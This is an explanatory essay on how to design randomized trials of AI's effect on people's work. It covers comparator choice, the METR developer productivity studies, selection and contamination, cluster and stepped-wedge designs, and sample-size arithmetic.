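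An older model is a good comparator for an upgrade, but it can't show whether either version helps people work better. If both make people's work worse and the new one does less harm, the upgrade will look like a success. *Study protocol for a randomized controlled trial of RealConsent2.0* addresses this problem in a different field, with a trial of a new version of a web programme that teaches young men to step in when they see risky behaviour involving alcohol. To find out whether the new version works, the researchers chose an unrelated online programme as the comparator. Whether it improves on the first version is a separate question, which requires comparing the two.

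When both arms have the same AI and only one has a safeguard, the difference in their results measures the safeguard's effect. In a 2026 trial of 72 physicians trained in AI, both arms had ChatGPT-5.1, and one also had a nudge against accepting its answers uncritically. A hospital that has already adopted the chatbot could use such a trial to decide whether to add the nudge. The trial can't show whether the chatbot improves doctors' decisions, because there was no arm without it.

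### Doctors with GPT-4, doctors without it, and GPT-4 alone

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, compared doctors who had GPT-4 with doctors who didn't, and then tested the model by itself. The trial ran from November 2023 to April 2024, so its results are dated, but its design is still instructive. The researchers recruited 92 doctors through email lists at three American universities and hospitals and randomly assigned 46 to each arm. The doctors had an hour to work through up to five written cases, based on real patients, about what to do next, such as which tests to order or how to follow up a lump on the lung. These questions often have several reasonable answers.

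Doctors in both arms could use their usual references, such as the medical database UpToDate and the internet. The AI arm also had GPT-4 through the paid version of ChatGPT, with basic instruction and live technical support. The researchers told the comparison arm not to use any language model. This is an add-on design, in which everyone gets the standard treatment and one arm also gets the new one. It tests whether doctors do better with GPT-4 and their usual references than with the references alone, but not whether GPT-4 could replace those references.

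Graders who didn't know which arm an answer came from gave the AI arm an average score of 43.0% and the comparison arm 35.7%. After allowing for differences between doctors and between cases, the researchers estimated the gain at 6.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.2. The scores look low because the marking scheme awarded points for every answer the experts considered reasonable, so 43% was not a failing grade. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case and tended to score higher when they wrote more. Adjusting for answer length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. Goh and colleagues suggest that using the model may have made doctors stop and think, and they propose a future trial with another comparison group told to pause and consider alternatives without AI.

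Even at the time of the trial, the comparison arm's conditions differed slightly from usual practice. Of its 46 doctors, 24 already used GPT more than once a month, and 11 of those used it at least weekly. Some may have worked without a tool they would normally have used. If so, the trial overstated what a hospital would have gained by offering them GPT-4.

The researchers also entered the cases into GPT-4 themselves, five times each. By itself the model scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it. The estimated difference was 0.9 points in the model's favour, but the interval ran from 7.2 points worse to 9.0 points better, so the trial was too small to show whether the doctors added anything. The researchers had refined their prompts in advance, while the doctors wrote their own after a little instruction. Ko and colleagues cite research in which the wording of a query changed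 a model's accuracy by between 8% and 50%. In both arms, the written cases supplied facts that a doctor in a clinic would have to get from the patient.

Even a precise AI-alone score can't replace a trial of people using the AI. The caseworkers tested by Gosciak and colleagues got many of the hardest questions wrong even when their simulated chatbot was always right. An AI-alone score is useful for deciding whether to automate a task, if the model gets its information in the same form as it would in practice.

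### When one tool has two effects

Suppose the insurer randomly assigns its claims handlers to three arms and counts the claims they settle on time. Handlers with no AI settle 48% on time. Those who work as usual, most of them with a general chatbot that the company already pays for, settle 58%. Those with a new specialist assistant settle 60%. The assistant improves on no AI by 12 percentage points and on usual practice by 2. Both figures are correct, and the existing chatbot accounts for the 10-point difference between them.

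The insurer needs the 2-point figure to decide whether to buy the assistant. Suppose it has 500 handlers who each process 100 claims a month, a late claim costs it $10, and the assistant costs $40 per handler per month, or $20,000 in total. A 2-point gain means 1,000 more claims settled on time each month, which saves $10,000, so the insurer would lose $10,000 a month on the assistant. An executive who had seen only the 12-point figure would expect 6,000 more claims on time, worth $60,000, and would sign the contract. The purchase would pay off if it let the insurer cancel old chatbot licences that cost more than $10,000 a month.

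The 12-point figure suits an insurer whose staff have no AI and won't get any unless it buys this tool. It would also help a company that already uses the assistant and is considering banning all AI after a data leak, although people who are used to the assistant may do worse without it than people who never had it.

Researchers have a practical reason to prefer the comparison with no AI, because larger gains take fewer people to detect. The number of people needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a 2-point gain takes about 36 times as many people as detecting a 12-point gain. Comparing with no AI is cheaper and makes the supplier's product look better, but the result may be useless to the buyer. *Early technology review* describes an expert panel that persuaded a company to switch to a comparator closer to current practice, which avoided a trial whose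 results would have been irrelevant to health professionals and payers.

Naming the comparator in the same sentence as the result makes the two figures much harder to confuse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a template that also includes the population, the task, the effect size with its confidence interval, and the period. For the insurer, the sentence would begin, "Among our claims handlers, access to the assistant raised on-time settlement by 2 percentage points, compared with the tools they already had."

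## Recruiting people who do not want to work without AI

A comparison with no AI needs people who will agree to work without it, and they are becoming hard to find among software developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in the second of two similar trials. In both, METR paid experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects, using AI on some tasks and not on others. The first trial ran from February to June 2025 and produced a clear result. In the second, which began that August, enough developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks that METR doesn't trust its own estimates.

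### The first study: early-2025 tools

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks, they could use no generative AI. Developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

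The developers defined each task before the coin toss, so AI couldn't change the number of tasks, although some developers did add extras to a task when they had AI. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or the changes programmers submitted. AI can raise both without getting more work done, because it may write wordier code, or programmers may split a job into smaller pieces.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts a 38% cut.

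The 19% isn't a simple comparison of average times, which would give 34%. By chance, the tasks in the AI arm were slightly bigger: developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the tasks in the other arm. The researchers allowed for this with a regression:

log(time taken) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI)

AI is 1 for tasks assigned by coin toss to allow AI and 0 for the others, and b compares the two groups among tasks that developers had expected to take equally long. The percentage change in time is e^b − 1, so a b of about 0.17 is a 19% increase. The assignment couldn't have influenced the forecasts because developers made them before the toss.

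This result applies to early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their code extremely well. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. The developers also knew which tasks allowed AI, which may have affected how they worked, and several admitted to overusing it because they were in an experiment. The finding about beliefs may outlast the slowdown. Even after weeks of doing the work, developers misjudged AI's effect by 39 percentage points, so asking users is a poor substitute for a trial.

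### The second study: 57 developers and an unreliable estimate

For the second study, METR recruited 47 new developers and brought back 10 from the first. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, and METR again randomized each task. By then, many open-source developers were using agents, AI programs such as Claude Code that carry out a long series of steps on their own.

Among the returning developers, allowing AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among the new ones, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, and the two studies sampled different kinds of work, so the change from the first study's 19% slowdown to the returning developers' 18% cut doesn't reliably measure a year's progress in AI.

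Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) write in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data are an unreliable signal of AI's effect. Based on conversations with participants, they think AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they consider the trial only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

### Selection before randomization

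METR lost potential participants because more developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour for tasks they chose themselves. One participant compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. The developers who stayed away were probably those who expected the most from AI.

In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they were withholding some tasks from the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

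Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, so the true average saving is 30%. If she withholds those four from the trial, the trial's estimate will be 10%. Recruiting more developers who do the same would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. The shortfall is the share of tasks withheld multiplied by the difference in average saving between the withheld tasks and the rest, here 0.4 times 50, or 20 percentage points.

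This kind of selection happens before randomization, so the comparison between the arms stays fair and the trial keeps its internal validity. The 10% is a correct estimate for the six tasks she submitted. But the selection weakens the trial's external validity, which is how well its result applies to people and tasks outside it. An employer deciding whether to buy AI for all of its programmers needs the 30% figure instead.

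The size of the shortfall in METR's case depends on whether developers can predict which tasks AI will help with. In the first study, their forecasts were far too optimistic overall but still somewhat useful for ranking tasks, since AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the biggest savings. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a similar pattern in the second study's public data. AI saved an estimated 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, 5% on the others and 6% overall.

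TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of those observed, which raised the estimated overall saving to 20%. Most of the increase comes from treating the missing developers as similar to the one participant with the largest estimated gain. By the same method, missing tasks alone would raise the saving only to about 10%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, since tasks like the one that would take 20 hours by hand may never have entered the data.

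The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also affected selection before randomization, by giving people less reason to join or to submit tasks that would be tedious without AI. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more, but both changed between the studies, so the data don't show how much each contributed. The lower pay makes it even harder to treat the two results as a trend.

Even a complete list of tasks can give a misleading estimate of AI's benefit if AI changes which tasks people do, as some developers said agents had. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten hours without it. If she would never have built it by hand, AI didn't save her nine hours. METR (2026) shows that the gain on the tasks people did before they had AI is at most the gain in the value of their work, which is at most the gain on the tasks they do now. A trial that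 uses the old tasks misses the benefit of switching to work that AI does well, while one that uses the new tasks counts time saved on work that nobody would otherwise have done.

Researchers can at least measure which people and tasks the trial is missing. They can record how many people decline and why, and ask each participant to list all the work she plans for the month, mark the tasks she won't submit, and forecast how long every task will take, including those. An employer with a shared queue of work can randomize every task in it, so that nobody chooses which tasks enter the trial.

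### Unequal completion and other problems after randomization

Losing data after randomization can make the arms differ for reasons unrelated to AI's effect, which damages internal validity. In the second study, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of his no-AI tasks.

Suppose, for example, that AI makes no difference to how long tasks take. Each arm gets eight tasks that take two hours and two that take ten, so the average in both is 3.6 hours. If developers give up on the two long tasks in the no-AI arm, the average there drops to two hours, and AI appears to make work take 80% longer. Adjusting for forecast times, as METR does, corrects this if developers knew beforehand which tasks would be long, but not if the tasks turned out harder than expected, and those are the ones people tend to abandon. In the first study, developers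 deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard.

Unequal completion probably doesn't explain the first study's slowdown. Apart from those 24, developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who finished every task were still 21% slower with AI. The researchers reviewed the deliberately dropped tasks and found no sign that developers had dropped them because of the coin toss. METR considered unfinished tasks a less severe problem than selection in the second study, but a trial needs to report them for each arm, because the total doesn't show whether the arms differ.

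Agents also made time hard to measure. A developer might spend 15 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and do something unrelated during the 45 minutes while it runs. If the task would have taken her an hour by hand, AI saved no elapsed time but cut her working time by 75%. Developers told METR that they found such time difficult to report. The problem arises mainly in the AI arm, so random assignment doesn't cancel it out, and it could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished code differed between the arms, in which case tasks that took the same time wouldn't represent the same amount of work.

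METR describes its estimates as a likely lower bound on the benefit of AI. That is reasonable, because the estimates would tend to understate the benefit if AI enthusiasts didn't take part, or if participants withheld tasks or abandoned those assigned to be done without AI. But the lower bound isn't guaranteed, since errors in recorded time could make the estimates overstate the benefit.

### Remedies and what they cost

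METR is exploring six other approaches, none of which solves every problem.

| Approach | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | More people join and follow their assignments | More money, and conditions further from ordinary work |
| Fixed tasks that researchers choose | Nobody can withhold a task | The tasks may not resemble people's own work, and people can still refuse to join |
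| AI for all of a developer's tasks or for none | Developers have less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people refuse, and the trial needs more participants |
| Records of ordinary AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | Users choose when to use AI, so chance no longer makes the groups comparable |
| Questionnaires | They are cheap and reach many people | People misjudge AI's effect on their own work |
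| Tests of AI working alone | Researchers don't need to recruit users | The result isn't an effect on human work |

Higher pay is the most direct remedy. If tasks averaged two hours, as in the first study, 800 tasks would cost $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150. The pay needed is likely to rise as people come to rely on AI more. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because the choice was hypothetical and it had to estimate the salaries.

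Since developers objected to doing half of their work without AI, researchers could also try withholding it from only a fifth of their tasks. If task times vary equally in both arms, this design needs about 56% more tasks for the same precision. It could still be cheaper than tripling everyone's pay if it recruits enough of the people who would have refused.

Fixed tasks stop people from withholding work, but they also remove the years of familiarity that made the first study realistic. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI made programmers 56% faster at building a very basic web server. That experiment also used different participants and tools from theirs, so the choice of task may explain only part of the difference in results. Fixed tasks also go out of date. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes about 50 tasks, replaced every few months, and estimates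 that testing a new model would cost roughly $10,000. At $50 an hour, that would pay for only four hours of human work per task, with nothing left for the AI.

METR has since tried a version in which nobody goes without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for giving a model further training. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design gives people much less reason to refuse to take part, but it covers only one task. Like any comparison with an older model, it is better suited to deciding whether to upgrade than whether to adopt AI.

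Questionnaires avoid the no-AI arm, but who takes part is still a problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded. The median estimates of the gain were three times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for the value of work. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could check the public work of two and concluded that both had overstated the change in value.

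Company records cover far more work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at firms after they adopt a tool with the change over the same period at firms that haven't yet adopted it. Coding productivity rose, but output rose by less. With agents, one reason was that colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. A trial that times individual tasks could easily miss such a delay. But because firms chose when to adopt, the estimate depends on the assumption that adopters and non-adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way.

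Two later attempts to measure AI's effect on research at Anthropic had no comparison arm. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated in July that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, a personal view that some of his colleagues dispute. He based the calculation on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and he assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as before. The first METR trial gives some reason to doubt that assumption. When AI was allowed, developers took longer to finish and wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, although the increase in code could have been due to chance.

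The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A small team spent 11 weeks examining performance data, staff surveys and other records, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. That share depends on the team's judgement of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, because no part of the company had worked without it for comparison.

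## Choosing what to randomize and limiting contamination

METR's developer trials randomized tasks, so each developer worked both with and without AI. Researchers can also randomize people, keeping each person in one arm for the whole trial, or randomize whole teams or sites. Randomizing larger units keeps AI users apart from the comparison arm, but it leaves fewer units to randomize, so the trial needs more participants for the same precision.

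### Contamination and spillover

Contamination occurs when people in the comparison arm use the tested AI or a comparable one. For example, a claims handler might borrow a colleague's login. Spillover occurs when AI use affects people who don't use it themselves, such as a handler who copies a letter template that a colleague wrote with the assistant.

Whether a given use of AI counts as contamination depends on the comparator. The chatbot that handlers already have belongs in the comparison arm if the insurer is comparing its new assistant with usual practice, but it contaminates the trial if the insurer is comparing the assistant with no AI.

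Contamination makes the arms more alike, so in a comparison with usual practice it shrinks the measured effect. Spillover can distort the result in either direction. Tips shared between arms shrink the effect. But if handlers with AI take the easy claims from a shared queue, the comparison arm is left with the hard ones and does worse than it would have without the trial, which makes the assistant look better than it is.

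Researchers rarely measure contamination. Magill, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, found that only 27 of 234 mental-health trials had tried to measure it. In the 23 trials that counted contaminated participants, the median was 13% of the comparison arm, and a quarter of these trials had about a third or more. Contamination could easily be higher in a trial that forbids the comparison arm to use AI, because anyone can open a chatbot on a phone.

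### Tasks, people, teams or sites

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomization based on how participants can affect one another. The table applies this recommendation to the four units and to two designs that also randomize timing.

| What researchers randomize | Learning | Colleagues | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
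| Tasks | What a person learns with AI helps or harms her work without it | A colleague who reviews tasks from both arms can carry ideas across | Little problem, since both kinds of task run side by side |
| People | A short trial may miss gains that come with practice | People share logins, tips and queues | Little problem if everyone starts together |
| Teams | As for people | Contact within a team does no harm, but teams may talk to each other | One disrupted team can shift the result |
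| Sites | As for people | Little contact, unless staff move between sites | A local event, such as a flu outbreak, can hit one arm harder |
| The order of two periods (crossover) | The first period changes how people work in the second | Those now using AI can help those who aren't | Random order balances a general trend, but an update between periods changes the tool |
| Each site's start date (stepped wedge) | Early sites get more practice than late ones | Staff at late sites may hear about the tool and start early | Most of the AI use comes late, so any trend can look like an effect |

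Randomizing tasks requires few participants, only 16 in METR's first trial. But a programmer who learns a technique from AI on one task may use it on a later no-AI task, and no trial rule can prevent this.

Randomizing people avoids this problem and can still give a large trial. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial in which Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, gave an AI assistant to a random 2,895 of its 5,940 newer customer-service agents for four weeks. Alibaba kept matching customers to agents with the same algorithm as before. Nobody had the assistant in the four weeks before the trial, so that period could serve as a baseline for each agent's performance. According to a formula in *Contamination* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2021), if baseline performance has a correlation of 0.7 with performance during the trial, adjusting for it multiplies the number of people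 needed by 1 − 0.7², which cuts it by about half.

The agents handled about 2.56 million chats, but these aren't independent observations, because each agent's chats all reflect the same habits and skill. A trial that assigns workers and measures outcomes for their customers or patients is therefore a cluster trial. The Kenyan clinic trial, which assigned clinicians together with all their patients, is another example.

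Trials can randomize customers when the AI deals with them directly. The retailer in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) randomized consumers in six of its experiments, one of which compared an AI chatbot with pre-programmed replies. Randomizing customers works less well if the same employee serves one group with AI and the other without it, since what she learns from the AI may affect how she serves the second group.

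Randomizing whole teams makes sense when people produce something together. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) assigned 450 Chinese students, in teams of three, to five conditions with different access to AI. With 30 teams per condition, researchers could expect to detect only large differences, of about 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) or more. By chance, the teams with the fullest access to AI were also somewhat less emotionally stable than those without it, but adjusting for such traits didn't reduce the estimated effect.

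### Crossover and stepped-wedge designs

In a crossover trial, each person or group works for one period with AI and one without it, in random order. Each participant serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out. The design works best if the first period does not affect results in the second.

Suppose caseworkers answer 60% of questions correctly without AI and 70% with it, and what they learn from using it raises their later unaided scores by 4 points. Those who start with AI score 70% and then 64%, while those who start without it score 60% and then 70%. The average is 70% with AI and 62% without, so the estimated gain is 8 points instead of 10. If using AI had instead lowered their later unaided scores by 4 points, the estimated gain would have been 12 points.

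Researchers can't easily predict which of these will happen. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a trial in which medical students who had spent a week studying orthopedics with ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an exam without AI than those who had used ordinary internet resources. In another trial, neither of two forms of AI access detectably changed scores on a later unaided exam. Drug researchers can wait for a drug to leave the body between periods, but waiting won't reliably remove what people have learned. Comparing only the first periods removes the problem, but it discards half the data and the design's main advantage.

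A stepped-wedge trial introduces the tool at one group of sites after another, in random order, until all sites have it. This suits employers that can't give a tool to everybody at once. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that companies already release products in phases, so studying a phased release needn't cost much. The order has to be random because managers might otherwise start with the offices where staff are keenest.

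The main difficulty is that error rates can change over calendar time for reasons unrelated to the tool. Suppose three offices start using a tool in months two, three and four, and the tool has no effect. For some other reason, the error rate in every office falls from 10% in month one to 9%, 8% and 7% in the following months. The average error rate is 9.3% across the months offices worked without the tool and 7.7% across the months they worked with it, so the tool appears to have prevented errors. Comparing offices within the same month removes this bias only if the trend was the same in every office, and no such comparison is possible in month four because every office has the tool by then.

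With few sites, that assumption is hard to check. Hemming and colleagues discuss a stepped-wedge trial of a drug to prevent bleeding after home births, which included just six health facilities in Uganda. The arms differed in size and in rates of HIV and anemia, which suggests that staff recruited different kinds of women once they knew who would get the drug. Under typical assumptions, Hemming and colleagues calculate that a trial randomizing individual women could have tolerated about 50% contamination before it needed a larger sample.

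### The price of clustering

People at the same site resemble each other because they share a manager, software and customers. The ninetieth person measured there therefore adds less information than the first. The design effect is the factor by which this multiplies the sample needed:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people measured in each cluster, and ρ (rho) is the intracluster correlation, the share of variation in the outcome that comes from differences between clusters. Clustering loses no precision when ρ is 0. If ρ is 1, everyone in a cluster has the same outcome, so measuring the whole cluster gives no more information than measuring one person.

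Even small values of ρ matter when clusters are large. With 90 people per cluster and a ρ of 0.0056, the design effect is about 1.5. With a ρ of 0.05, it is 5.45, so a trial that would need 1,000 people if they were assigned individually needs 5,450. Adding clusters helps much more than measuring more people in each one.

Contamination also shrinks the difference between the arms, so the trial needs a larger sample. Let p1 be the share of the AI arm that uses AI and p0 the share of the comparison arm that does. If AI raises each user's success by 10 points and nobody affects anyone else, the arms differ by 10 × (p1 − p0) points. The sample needed grows with the inverse square of that difference, so it is about 1/(p1 − p0)² times what it would be if everyone in the AI arm and nobody in the comparison arm used AI. That factor is 1/0.8², or 1.56, with shares of 100% and 20%, and 1/0.6², or 2.8,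 with shares of 80% and 20%.

The next table shows the combined effect of clustering and contamination on the sample size of a trial that would need 1,000 people if it had neither and if everyone in the AI arm used the AI.

| Design | 100% use AI in one arm, 20% in the other | 80% use AI in one arm, 20% in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Individual randomization | 1,560 | 2,780 |
| Clusters of 90, ρ = 0.0056, contamination prevented | 1,500 | 2,340 |
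| Clusters of 90, ρ = 0.05, contamination prevented | 5,450 | 8,520 |
| Clusters of 90, ρ = 0.0056, contamination unchanged | 2,340 | 4,160 |
| Clusters of 90, ρ = 0.05, contamination unchanged | 8,520 | 15,140 |

Clustering requires a smaller sample only when ρ is tiny and clustering prevents the contamination. In the right-hand column it still requires 2,340 people, because putting a whole office in the AI arm doesn't make the reluctant 20% use the tool. The last two rows matter most for general-purpose chatbots. Assigning whole offices stops handlers from borrowing a colleague's login but not from using ChatGPT on their phones.

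*Contamination in trials* (Torgerson, 2001) argues against randomizing clusters by default. It cites a trial of counselling for people at risk of heart disease, which needed 1,282 participants under individual randomization to detect a fall in smoking from 50% to 41%, but 2,000 under the cluster design the researchers chose. Torgerson calculates that individually randomizing 2,000 people would have allowed for up to 20% contamination. He concludes that cluster trials need fewer people than individually randomized trials only when contamination exceeds 30%.

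That threshold applies only when the design effect is about 2, because 30% contamination roughly doubles the required sample. If everyone in the AI arm uses the tool, the general formula from Hemming and colleagues puts break-even at 1 − 1/√(design effect), which is 18% contamination for a design effect of 1.5 and 57% for one of 5.45. *Contamination in trials of educational interventions* (Keogh-Brown, Bachmann and colleagues, 2007) reached a similar view from simulations, where individual randomization was usually more likely than cluster randomization to detect an effect despite contamination.

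A larger sample makes a diluted effect easier to detect but doesn't undo the dilution. At 50% contamination, a real gain of 10 points looks like 5, and a buyer might wrongly reject the tool. Cluster trials, however, often recruit participants after everyone knows which arm their site is in. A clinic that has just received an AI tool may look harder for suitable patients than one that hasn't. Torgerson describes a diabetes trial in which the treatment clusters identified about 25% more eligible patients than the comparison clusters. The resulting bias can go in either direction, so readers can't treat the measured effect as a lower limit on the real one, as they often can with contamination. Researchers can avoid this bias by listing participants before assigning sites, or by analysing everyone in the records.

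If the likely amount of contamination is unknown, a pilot can measure it. *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* describes a school trial of a lesson and text messages about toothbrushing, which began by assigning year groups within schools, with the option of moving to whole schools. *Promoting smoking cessation and preventing relapse to tobacco use* sets a threshold in advance for a trial on quitting smoking. If the treatment appears to have influenced more than 30% of the comparison arm, the researchers will consider assigning whole hospital wards in the main trial.

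### Nineteen practices and one software licence

Some software can't be restricted to individual clinicians, so whole sites have to be randomized. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Hill, Birkinshaw and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that guides clinicians through decisions about back, joint and muscle pain. The tool follows pathways built on national guidelines and isn't a chatbot, but it raises the same design problem. Once a practice had installed it, every clinician there could open it, so the researchers randomized whole general practices in the English West Midlands. Nineteen took part, ten with the tool and nine without. In the Kenyan trial, researchers could switch the AI on or off for each clinician. It is worth asking a supplier for that feature before accepting a cluster design.

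The trial covered 10,182 patients, an average of 536 per practice. Hill and colleagues had planned for a ρ of 0.01. At that practice size, the design effect is about 6.4, so the patients provided roughly as much information as 1,600 individually assigned ones. The actual correlations were higher than expected. At a ρ of 0.05, the trial would have been equivalent to one with fewer than 370 individually assigned patients.

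The results were correspondingly imprecise. Clinicians sent 6.5% of patients for scans in practices with the tool and 4.1% in the others. The interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.72 to 3.52, which is compatible with anything from a moderate fall to a very large rise. Across all patients, the only statistically significant difference was in recorded advice on exercise and self-management, which 28.5% received with the tool available and 17.0% without it.

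Low use reduced the trial's power even more than clustering did. Clinicians opened the tool for only 365 of the 4,268 patients in its arm (8.6%), and two of the ten practices never used it. If the tool affected only those 365 patients and no one used it in the comparison arm, the formula above implies that detecting the effect would take about 135 times as many people as if clinicians had used the tool for everyone. The low rate of use is still an important finding in itself for a health service deciding whether to install the tool. In interviews, clinicians complained of little time and poor integration with their other software. The supplier has since built the tool fully into the two main records systems.

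The trial's headline result favors the tool more strongly than a like-for-like count does. Reviewers found poor care in 2 of 60 patients whose clinicians had used the tool and in 15 of 60 comparison patients, but the researchers counted poor care in the first group only at consultations where the clinician had opened the tool, and at every consultation in the second. When they counted every consultation in both groups, the figures were 8 and 15, and the evidence for a difference was borderline. Even that comparison lacks the protection of random assignment, because clinicians chose which patients to use the tool for.

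### Keeping AI out of the comparison arm

Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested several ways to limit contamination and spillover without clustering, including giving participants locked-down laptops or blocking AI sites on the network. These measures stop casual use, but participants can still use AI on their phones. If only the comparison arm gets locked-down laptops, any inconvenience they cause becomes part of the measured effect, so both arms should have the same machines with different permissions.

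Separate schedules, or recruitment from scattered places, keep participants in different arms from talking to each other, but they don't prevent AI use at home. Separate schedules can also create a difference between the arms if one always works in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so researchers should rotate the slots. However, few employers will rearrange shifts for months to suit a trial.

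Usage logs show how often people in the comparison arm open the tool, but they don't cover personal accounts, and they record use of a borrowed login under its owner's name. Using the logs to remove anyone who broke the rules, as some practitioners would, can distort the result more than the contamination does. Suppose the insurer's assistant raises the share of handlers who clear their backlog from 50% to 60%. In the comparison arm of 500, the 100 who are furthest behind secretly use a chatbot. Without it, 20 of them would have cleared their backlog, along with 230 of the other 400. If researchers remove the 100, the comparison arm's rate becomes 230 out of 400, or 57.5%, and the measured gain shrinks from 10 points to 2.5. The two arms are no longer comparable, because the AI arm still includes its own struggling handlers. It is better to keep everyone in the analysis and report how many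 used AI.

Several practitioners preferred giving participants a reason to comply over trying to catch those who don't. Researchers could pay participants a fixed sum for following their assignment. Rewarding good performance is riskier. It makes people try as hard as they would at work, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it also tempts people in the comparison arm to cheat by using AI. For example, a handler in that arm who earns a bonus for each claim she settles has a reason to open a chatbot.

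In an amnesty survey, participants can admit after the trial that they used AI, without losing pay or facing any other penalty. This can reveal use on personal phones that logs miss. It probably still undercounts use, because participants may forget what they did or distrust the promise of no penalty, especially when it comes from an employer that bans chatbots. The answers still help researchers estimate p0, which they need to calculate the complier effect, the average effect on people who use AI only if assigned to it.

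### Using a language model to sharpen the estimate

Clustering and contamination both require larger samples, but a trial can recover some of the lost precision by adjusting for predicted outcomes. METR used developers' forecasts of how long each task would take. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) used predictions that GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, made from information collected before the treatment.

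The model's direct predictions were useless because it predicted that none of 1,003 people arrested on drug charges would be arrested again. The researchers instead showed it two cases at a time, asked which was more likely to have the outcome, and counted how often it chose each case. They combined this score with the study's other background data to predict every participant's outcome, then compared the differences between actual and predicted outcomes across arms. This removes variation unrelated to the treatment when the predictions are good. The method can learn to ignore bad predictions, which don't bias the estimate as long as they don't depend on which arm the person is in.

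The benefit varied greatly. In a trial of whether free online access increases citations to scientific papers, the model used titles and abstracts, which an ordinary statistical adjustment can't use directly. For papers in the journal *Science*, precision improved as much as if the sample had been nearly 50% larger. There was no gain for the repeat arrests. In a trial of an algebra course with 19,053 students, whose earlier test scores already predicted their results well, the gain was equivalent to adding 3% more students. Lowe and colleagues expect the method to help most in small trials with text or images and little other background data. A trial of an AI programming assistant could be one of these, since each task usually comes with a written description.

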